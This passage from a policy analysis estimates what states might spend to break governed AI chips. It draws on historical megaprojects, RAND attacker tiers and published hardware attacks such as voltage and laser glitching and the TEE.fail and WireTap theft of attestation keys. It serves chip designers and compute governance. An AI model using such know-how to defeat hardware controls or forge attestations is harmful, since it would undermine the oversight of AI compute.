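The calculation is hard to trust because nobody can tell a 0.16% chance of world domination from a 0.016% chance, and whoever does the calculation can make *D* as large as they like. Governments hear similar arguments about other risks, such as asteroids and pandemics, and they plainly don't spend as much as the formula implies on all of them. The formula shows that a government could rationally value compute very highly, but not that any government does.

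The formula does suggest that states nearly level in the race would want the chips most. A state far behind is unlikely to finish first even with another 100,000 chips, and a state far ahead may not need them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two competing states and finds that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when they are nearly level.

Fear can give states as strong a reason as ambition to value frontier AI compute. Patell and Guest write about foreign governments that worry the United States might use AI to threaten their survival. These governments might take extreme steps even if a decisive advantage proved technically impossible, because they would act on what they believed at the time.

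Compute could also be worth billions to a state that doesn't seek to dominate others. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years later, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines and expects to keep them in service for decades. In this scenario, sensors that would otherwise have arrived long after the submarines' planned retirement would exist before the last one first went on patrol. A country that relies on hidden submarines for its nuclear deterrent would pay a great deal to learn about such sensors before its rivals did.

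### Why compute may be worth much less

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to domination. Patell and Guest point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. It might have to find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops almost everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could do this against an opponent who takes countermeasures. If he is right, *q* is tiny for a contest between nuclear powers. Those powers might still want compute to find the countermeasures, but that is a much smaller prize than world domination.

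A second criticism concerns speed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to arrive, because companies have to turn new capabilities into products and users then have to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an early estimate that people used generative AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Armed forces face a similar delay, because they can't use a better weapon design in war until someone builds the weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly.

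If that is right, *D* accrues over many years, and a state has little reason to pay a large premium for compute now. The chips it unlocks in 2026 will be obsolete long before most of the benefits appear, and it can buy better ones later. It would gain more by spending the money on training, procurement and factories.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI spreads slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Adoption has been quick inside AI companies. Anthropic reports, in figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. An intelligence explosion needs rapid adoption only inside AI labs, so slow adoption by businesses and governments would not prevent one. It could still delay military use of the resulting AI, except perhaps in cyber operations,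 where the product is software and there is little hardware to build.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument about slow adoption to jobs and the economy. Somebody who wants to do harm can use a new capability without waiting for a large organisation to adapt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about how easily rivals can catch up. The core techniques are well known, and they think rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. They add that a well-resourced state can probably steal the models. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five reliably stops the best-resourced state operations. They also doubt that a small lead is enough, because very advanced AI might let a state dominate a country with today's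 systems but not one that is only slightly behind.

Fast followers reduce *q* because a lead of a few months may never become decisive, except perhaps in an intelligence explosion. But a follower still needs compute to run what it has copied or stolen. A state with a stolen model and too few chips would value unlocked compute more after the theft than before.

Costs fall over time in Sytsma's model, so a patient state can wait for the price to drop and should pay a premium today only for the time it saves. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could undermine controls that rely on scarce hardware. By the same reasoning, such a breakthrough could make an expensive attack on that hardware pointless if the state then had enough ordinary chips.

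A leader should also subtract the expected loss from the risks of racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with humans losing control of AI, which would be a disaster for the winning country too. Suppose that, in the example, using the chips for a rushed programme raised the chance of such a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, and the leader counted the disaster as a $20 trillion loss. The expected loss would be $20 billion, which would cancel the entire gain. The argument from small probabilities can therefore support either racing or holding back, depending on which disaster the leader finds easier to imagine.

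### What governments say

American leaders talk as if the stakes were enormous. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

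Patell and Guest explain why statements like these carry little information. A signal is convincing when someone who didn't mean it would be unwilling to pay for it. A country that mobilises troops in a crisis shows that it cares about the outcome, because mobilising is expensive. A slogan costs nothing, and an advisory commission's recommendation doesn't commit any money either. Talk of a race is also useful for arguing against rules. The Trump administration presents the removal of "unnecessary regulatory barriers" as part of winning, and OpenAI told the government that copyright rules would hurt the country's chances against China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

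By contrast, China's official plans emphasize use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that thinks AI is a normal technology might write much the same plan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments shows a race to AGI, and Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026. But China would have good reason to keep quiet about such a race, because the United States would probably tighten its export controls if China publicly named AGI as its goal.

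In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The same month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The talks suggest that both governments take the subject seriously, but they don't commit either side to giving up any compute. The accord is voluntary, so neither event helps much in estimating *S*.

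### Public money and company money

Spending is better evidence than rhetoric, because a government that pays $1 billion for something presumably thinks it is worth at least $1 billion. The amounts that governments have clearly spent on frontier AI are small compared with the rhetoric. Patell and Guest mention US defence awards in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, so the four together would come to at most $800 million. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at CNAS, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. That would be about $8 billion or $9 billion a year, much of it for things other than frontier compute. Scharre calls the contest an "adoption competition". His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) had already argued that AI did not qualify as an arms race because states were spending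 too little on it.

Larger public programmes have several purposes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for American semiconductor factories, and China's third national chip fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. These programmes also support the supply of chips for cars, phones and weapons, create jobs, and protect against the effects of a war over Taiwan. We cannot tell from these totals how much the governments would have spent if frontier AI did not exist. The same is true of China's long effort to build its own lithography machines.

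Public compute programmes are more direct evidence of how much states value AI compute. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia chips, the same number as in the last section's example. But the department planned it as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, and mainly for science. A month later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, with an executive order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The order didn't provide a comparable budget, because executive orders can't appropriate money.

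Companies spend far more. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. In China, Alibaba announced a plan to invest over $53 billion to reach superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues. This spending reflects what investors hope to earn, so it is evidence of the market value of compute. The break-even formula counts market value separately, so it would be a mistake to add this spending to what states are willing to pay.

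Public budgets can understate how much a state values AI compute when companies are paying for it. The United States has little reason to build its own frontier data centres if private investors are already doing so and the government can buy the results. Patell and Guest expect that it might procure strategic capabilities this way, or become more closely involved with the companies later. Public spending therefore sets only a minimum for how much a state values compute, and the actual value may be far higher.

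The minimum is even less useful for estimating what a government would pay for an attack on governed chips. A government would be most likely to pay for such an attack when export controls or an agreement had blocked commercial purchases, so private investors could no longer buy compute on its behalf.

### Chips that governments sell and refuse

Export decisions are probably the most informative behaviour, because governments making them must choose between compute and something else they want. When the United States restricts exports, its companies lose sales and its government loses tax revenue, so the government must think that keeping the chips from China is worth at least that much. It tightened the rules repeatedly after 2022, and the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 extended controls to more chips and to some AI models, as Petrie and colleagues describe. The Trump administration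 dropped that framework in May 2025.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful though no longer leading chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would bring in $3 billion, and the government would receive $750 million. The administration presumably did not believe the numbers in the example above, which imply that it would be giving its rival $20 billion of strategic value for $3 billion in sales.

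Officials could have allowed the H200 sale and still thought AI was important. They may have expected that China would otherwise use its own chips, so that the H200s would add little to its chance of finishing first. They may also have wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Both are reasons to think that Δ*w* is small for these chips, and both are compatible with a very large *D*. Still, the sale is hard to reconcile with the view that a lead of a few months decides who runs the world.

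The American decision also shows only what the seller thought, but a designer of governed chips needs to know what the buyer would pay to break them. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. A government that put a premium of $200,000 on every chip, as the state in the example does, would be unlikely to refuse them at the list price.

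One explanation is that China did not value frontier compute very highly at the time. Another is that it was willing to give up some compute temporarily to build an industry that no foreign government could cut off, which would be consistent with valuing compute very highly in the long run. A state worried about back doors may also pay less for a chip that it thinks someone else controls, and may be more willing to pay to take that control away.

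### What officials believe

It would be simpler to ask officials how likely they think a decisive advantage is and what they would pay to get one first, but researchers usually cite surveys of other groups. Rendall and colleagues rely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Roussel and colleagues cite polls of the public, one of which found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

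Patell and Guest report that after DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. This suggests that a private laboratory's breakthrough could raise what a rival government is willing to pay, even if the US government had nothing to do with it. The finding is rare evidence of opinion close to a government, but these researchers don't set the budget.

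Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They also think a government might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A technical result that nobody in government had planned for could therefore raise *S* as suddenly as the crisis in the last section's example. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

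## What states have spent to acquire strategic technology

A leader who decides that AI compute is worth $20 billion still has to find the money, the people and the time. Past programmes give some idea of what governments can manage. Their costs range from perhaps $25 million a year for a uranium plant based on stolen designs to well over $100 billion for landing people on the Moon. The 2026 prices below are approximate, converted using US inflation, and some of the original costs are guesses.

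### The bomb and the Moon

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion in 2026 prices. At its peak in 1944, about 125,000 people worked on it. The US Army took over the work in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for $74 million, or 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. More than 80% went to the sites in Tennessee and Washington state that produced enriched uranium and plutonium.

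General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not know which production method would work, so he paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, contractors built one uranium plant that used magnets ($478 million), another that forced gas through porous barriers ($512 million) and a small one that used heat ($16 million). Groves also paid for reactors in Washington state to make plutonium, which offered a separate route to a bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs, and when they found in 1944 that the simpler one would not work with plutonium, a team was already working on the other.

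The Soviet Union started a small atomic laboratory in 1943 and a crash programme in August 1945, and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the cost in dollars, because planners set the prices and prisoners did much of the mining and construction. The CIA estimated in 1950 that the programme employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved them one or two years. They were already designing their own bomb, lighter and nearly twice as powerful, which they tested in 1951. Espionage did not provide uranium, which was probably the tightest constraint. Soviet teams searching defeated Germany found more than 100 tonnes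 of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, reportedly said this saved a year.

President Kennedy decided in 1961 to send people to the Moon, and the Apollo programme first landed them there in 1969. It employed about 400,000 people at its peak. NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, or around $250 billion in 2026 prices, although narrower accounting gives about $150 billion.

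*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compares the two projects with American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. According to Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*, Stine put annual spending in 2008 dollars at $4.4 billion for Manhattan, $7 billion for Apollo and slightly under $3.4 billion for energy research, which achieved relatively little. Manhattan and Apollo each cost 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, while energy research never cost more than 0.1%. Manhattan peaked at about 1% of federal spending, during a world war, and Apollo at a little over 2%.

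The same effort today, at 0.4% of GDP, would cost the United States about $120 billion a year and China about $80 billion. Three years at the Chinese rate would total $240 billion. To exhaust that budget, a defender would have to make each of 100,000 governed chips cost $2.4 million to break. The most that a large state could raise is therefore too high to be a useful design target for a chip designer. The more relevant figure is how much of that money the state would commit to breaking the chips.

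### One submarine

Project Azorian is a better guide to what a state might pay for a rival's secrets. In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific with nuclear missiles on board. The Soviet navy could not find the wreck, but the US Navy found it almost five kilometres down. The CIA then had a ship built with an enormous claw to lift the submarine. The cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes wanted to mine the seabed.

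In the summer of 1974 the crew raised the submarine partway before the claw broke and most of the wreck fell back. They recovered a forward section containing the bodies of six sailors. The CIA has never published a full account of what else was in it. Newspapers exposed the project early in 1975, and the government dropped its plan for a second attempt.

Estimates of the cost run from $350 million to $800 million, or about $2.3 billion to $5.4 billion in 2026 prices. Even the higher figure, which was spread over six years, was only about 0.05% of one year's US output. The same share today would be about $16 billion.

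Azorian resembles an attack on governed chips. The CIA wanted what was inside a rival's hardware, had to develop new equipment to reach it, and could not be sure the equipment would work. It also needed secrecy, and the project ended once the operation was no longer secret. But the CIA had a single target, a submarine, and did not have to repeat the operation 100,000 times, so its spending corresponds to the development cost *F*, not the cost per chip *c*.

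### Two poorer states

Pakistan's uranium programme relied heavily on theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He went home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that sold the parts. By the mid-1980s his laboratory at Kahuta, which employed several thousand people, could produce uranium for weapons, and Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998.

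Khan later claimed that Kahuta had cost $20 million to $25 million a year, or up to about $100 million in 2026 prices. That annual cost was about 0.1% of Pakistan's GDP in 1980. Khan liked to boast about how cheap Kahuta was, and his figure leaves out the bomb design and the country's separate plutonium work. Even if the true cost was several times higher, it was a tiny fraction of the Manhattan Project's.

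Iraq spent far more and failed. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, mainly with the magnet-based method that Oak Ridge had used in the 1940s. The method was inefficient, but much of the American research was public, and Iraq could make or import many of the parts without attracting attention. International inspectors discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. By then it employed more than 7,000 people but had produced less than a kilogram of enriched uranium, none of it suitable for a bomb.

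A widely repeated estimate is that Iraq spent $10 billion on its nuclear weapons program, or nearly $30 billion in 2026 prices. This may be much too high, since nobody has published reliable accounts. If it is right, Iraq spent about 2% of its GDP each year, five times the Manhattan Project's peak share of American GDP, and got nothing usable. The contrast with Pakistan suggests that a poor state's budget is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. Khan had a working modern design and a list of suppliers, while Iraq was trying to make an old method work with inexperienced engineers.

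### China's chip programme

China is trying to produce advanced chips without foreign equipment. Like an attacker on governed chips, it wants compute that no foreign government can restrict. Its national chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total is close to $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time, or about $120 billion in 2026 prices. If managers invest the latest round over five years, it will come to about 0.05% of China's GDP a year, an eighth of the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP. Local governments and state banks have added a great deal more.

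The hardest part is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a very short wavelength to print the smallest circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not produced working chips.

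People who know the project say former ASML engineers were essential to it. Some worked under false names, with matching identity cards. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. The laboratory salvaged components from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography machine parts while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

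Reuters gives no total budget but mentions thousands of engineers, coordinated by the electronics company Huawei. If 5,000 people each earn $150,000 a year (both numbers are guesses), payroll alone would be $750 million a year.

Despite China's spending, its researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML's lithography machines. Each Zeiss mirror takes months to produce. One Chinese institute has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, which suggests that it is short of people rather than money.

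The Chinese government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Even 2030 would be only five years after the prototype, whereas ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Former ASML engineer Jeff Koch pointed out that Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the technology works.

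More recent news gives reasons to doubt both dates. A Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). In the autumn of 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source, without switching it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, and expects to need another three to five years to commercialise the device. It apparently measures the output before the collecting mirrors lose some of the light. ASML's machines were still far too slow for mass production when they had 125 to 150 watts left after those mirrors.

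*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspect that the announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also thinks China has a very long way to go, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ "trái tim" của cỗ máy EUV*, although he has an obvious interest in reassuring his investors. In November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million, a very small sum for this technology, for a light source with a different type of laser (*На пути к передовому китайскому литографу*, 2026).

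China has made more progress with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun mass production and plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the comparable figure for ASML at 130 machines a year.

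| Programme | Cost at the time | In 2026 prices | Share of GDP | Main period | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $1.9bn | $35bn | 0.4% at peak | 1942–45 | 125,000 at peak | Working bombs |
| Soviet bomb | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1945–49 | 330,000–460,000 (CIA estimate) | Working bomb |
| Apollo | $25.4bn | $150–250bn | 0.4% at peak | 1961–72 | 400,000 at peak | Six Moon landings |
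| Azorian | $350–800m | $2.3–5.4bn | About 0.01% a year | 1968–74 | Not published | Part of one submarine |
| Pakistan (Kahuta) | $20–25m a year, as claimed | Up to $100m a year | About 0.1% a year | From 1976 | Several thousand | Weapon-grade uranium |
| Iraq | Up to $10bn | Up to $30bn | Up to 2% a year | 1981–91 | Over 7,000 | No bomb |
| China's chip funds | About $100bn raised | $120bn | About 0.05% a year (latest round) | From 2014 | Not comparable | Continuing |
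| China's EUV machine | Not published | Not published | Unknown | From about 2019 | Thousands of engineers | Prototype, no chips |

### The budgets that security planners assume

People who design security for AI companies usually assume that attackers will spend much less than states have spent to acquire strategic technology. The best-known scale for classifying attacks comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report on the theft of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories by the people, time and money behind one operation.

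| Category | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
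| OC5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

An OC5 team has expertise years ahead of what is publicly known and a budget of $1 billion, which is large for a cyber operation. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for all cyber operations in 2020, and an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's entire cyber effort. But by even the lowest estimate, the CIA spent more than $1 billion in today's money on a single submarine. The Manhattan Project cost about 35 times the OC5 team's budget.

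This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the OC5 budget comes on top of infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades, while the Manhattan Project had to build nearly everything from scratch. RAND warns that a state's extra cost for one more attack is much lower than the full cost of developing the capability. A designer who adds up what an outsider would pay for every step will therefore overestimate the cost to a state that already has the laboratory.

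A budget of this size also suits weight theft better than an attack on chips. A thief needs to copy the file only once, but opening chips one at a time means repeating the work for each chip. Opening 100,000 chips at the $10,000 each assumed in the earlier example would use up the whole $1 billion, leaving nothing to develop the attack. With a class break, an attack that works on every chip of the same design, the same budget might be enough.

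RAND found that experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, which it labels OC5. Some thought that the defences it recommends against criminal syndicates would stop everyone, while others said that no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that protection against OC5 was not yet possible. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, said that protection against OC5 would be enough even for a Manhattan Project for AI facing a rival like China.

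RAND has since extended the scale to cover the theft of research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps OC5 as the highest of its five attacker categories. For governed chips, it would be reasonable to add a sixth category, for attackers with budgets in the billions, since a state can own the hardware and may not need to hide. Azorian is a precedent for a secret operation of that size.

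### Buying time

The Manhattan Project's duplicate plants were wasteful in hindsight, but they saved time. A state that could attack a chip's firmware, its keys or its enclosure would face the same tradeoff. Suppose each approach costs $1 billion, takes two years and has a 30% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent. If the state tries all three at once, it spends $3 billion and has a 66% chance of at least one success after two years.

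If the state tries the approaches one at a time and stops when one works, it has the same overall chance of success and spends $2.19 billion on average. But this may take six years, and by then the chips will probably be obsolete for frontier training. A state that values the compute at $20 billion would readily pay an extra $810 million on average to finish within two years. The real chance of success would be lower, because the approaches would share staff and equipment, and a well-designed chip might defeat all of them for the same reason.

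Chinese groups are similarly pursuing several approaches to lithography at once. Asia Times (2025) cites Chinese media reports of two teams working on EUV light sources, and the start-ups are trying further variations. These parallel efforts may owe as much to competition for investors as to a government plan.

### Stolen designs and scarce skills

Fuchs, Khan and the former ASML engineers each saved a foreign programme years of work, but those programmes still needed a large domestic effort. Soviet scientists checked the stolen information with their own experiments, partly because their political leaders feared that it was false. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's smuggling network, reportedly for $100 million or more, but without a large domestic effort it had assembled very little by the time it gave up the programme in 2003.

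Someone attacking governed chips would also want inside help, such as circuit layouts, test procedures or a former employee who knows where the sensors are. Such theft does not require a huge budget. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every level of the scale. The Shenzhen graduates show how a state can then turn a few experts' knowledge into routine work for many people, and a similar team could practise on governed chips.

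Equipment is probably less of an obstacle to breaking chip security than it was to the other programmes. The Soviet Union could not buy enough uranium at any price, and China cannot buy Zeiss's best mirrors. The microscopes and ion-beam tools used in chip laboratories are ordinary commercial products, and large states already own many of them. A shortage of skilled people is more likely to be the tighter limit, because even a well-funded state can't train them quickly.

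### Why the precedents can mislead

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they worked, but states have also spent heavily on projects that failed. The United States spent fifteen years and about $1 billion, more than $10 billion in today's money, on a nuclear-powered aircraft that had never flown when Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches. East Germany put roughly 14 billion marks into microelectronics in the late 1980s and used its secret police to obtain Western equipment. Its engineers presented a sample of an advanced memory chip in 1988 but never mass-produced it. In China, the chipmaker HSMC announced a 128 billion yuan project in Wuhan that collapsed without making any commercial chips.

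These failures affect the estimate of success more than the estimate of spending, because governments paid for them too. In the earlier example, a state needed only a 13% chance of success to justify a $3 billion development effort, so a long list of failed megaprojects should not reassure a defender much. The spending estimates are biased upward, however, because historians write about the programmes that governments funded lavishly and seldom about those that finance ministries refused.

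Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who argue that the two projects succeeded partly because they had a single government customer, whereas new energy technology needs millions of people to adopt it. Breaking chip security looks more like the Manhattan Project in this respect, because the state itself would use the compute.

But most of the Manhattan Project's budget paid for factories to make scarce material. Someone attacking governed chips already has the scarce material, the chips, and only has to unlock them. Los Alamos is a closer comparison. It cost $74 million, or about $1.3 billion today. That is near the top of RAND's scale and would cover developing an attack, but not necessarily carrying it out on every chip.

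A government would also find it harder to win political support for breaking chips than for building them. A chip factory creates jobs, supplies the armed forces and keeps producing for years. An attack on one generation of chips yields a fixed stock of hardware that is already ageing, and the officials responsible can't take public credit for it if it has to stay secret. So China's government would not necessarily spend as much on an attack as the $47 billion in its latest chip fund.

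How much the Chinese government would spend also depends on how soon China has working EUV lithography. If Chinese factories could make enough good chips by 2030, those chips would be a cheaper alternative and would limit what an attack is worth. If the sceptics are right and EUV takes another decade, the government might pay much more to unlock foreign chips.

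## What published attacks on secure hardware have cost

How much a state would spend matters only relative to what an attack would cost. Nobody has published the cost of breaking a governed AI chip, because no manufacturer yet sells one hardened against its owner. But researchers and hobbyists have broken many other protected devices, and they often report their equipment and how long they took. Several of these attacks needed less than $1,000 of equipment, though some took months to prepare.

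### A prize for reading one secret

In August 2024 the British company Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small, cheap chip that runs a single device). Its defences include Secure Boot and circuits that detect voltage glitches. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody managed it, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

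The attacks listed in *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) used widely varying equipment: two disturbed the supply voltage, one used a laser, one used electromagnetic pulses and one used a focused ion beam. Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham needed only voltage equipment and an unmodified chip, but he called the work a multi-month project with many dead ends. A five-person team from the security company IOActive used the ion beam, which Hackaday (2025) notes "isn't cheap". When Raspberry Pi announced the results, the IOActive team could recover only a combination of each pair of neighbouring bits, not the separate bits.

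Laser attacks can get past the glitch detectors and have become much cheaper. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection* reports that Fraktal, a Finnish security company, published a design for a laser attack rig that anyone can build for about $500. Fraktal says such work previously required equipment worth hundreds of thousands of euros. After the contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of how costly and complex laser attacks are.

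Finding where to aim the laser may now cost more than the laser itself. Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) describes a later attack by Ledger Donjon, the security team at a cryptocurrency wallet maker. The team also recovered the secret, but first needed specialised microscopy to locate the target.

Raspberry Pi's next contest has been harder to win. In July 2025 the company offered $20,000 for extracting a key from its hardened encryption software by measuring signals such as the chip's power use. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the company switched off one of the main defences to make the task easier and later set the deadline at 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*). A reader commented that the bounty was far too low to attract capable people, which seems plausible because several months of an expert's time can easily be worth more than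 $20,000. The unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence of how well the chip would resist an attacker who employs experts.

These contestants also had an easier task than someone who wants to unlock an AI chip, because they only had to read a secret. Muench and colleagues warn that some of the modifications are irreversible and may destroy the chip. A state that wants to forge reports could accept losing the chip, since it needs only the key, but a state that wants the compute has to keep it working.

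### Minutes with a server

Many server processors include a trusted execution environment (TEE), which keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. A TEE can also sign an attestation that it ran the software the customer asked for. Cloud companies sell this protection as "confidential computing". Its attestations are probably the closest thing in commercial use to the signed reports that a governed chip would produce.

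In 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) made by Intel and AMD. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. For one of the attacks, Battering RAM, researchers in Belgium and Britain built the interposer for less than €50, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved. The attack defeated both companies' TEEs on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that the same group had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment.

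A team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000 (SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). In 45 minutes, it extracted the key an Intel server uses to sign attestations (SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). Anyone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

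Researchers at the same two universities then published TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer servers with DDR5 memory and also costs less than $1,000. In some cases it obtained signing keys even from fully updated machines, according to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes an estimate that the attack takes three minutes, and adds that the attacker must also compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system. A state that owns the server can do this easily because it installs the operating system itself.

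TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects AI workloads on its chips. With keys stolen from the server's processor, the researchers could run an AI workload without any TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation check. They didn't have to open the Nvidia chip. A verifier of governed chips therefore can't rely on even a genuine report from the accelerator if the report also depends on a weaker component in the same server.

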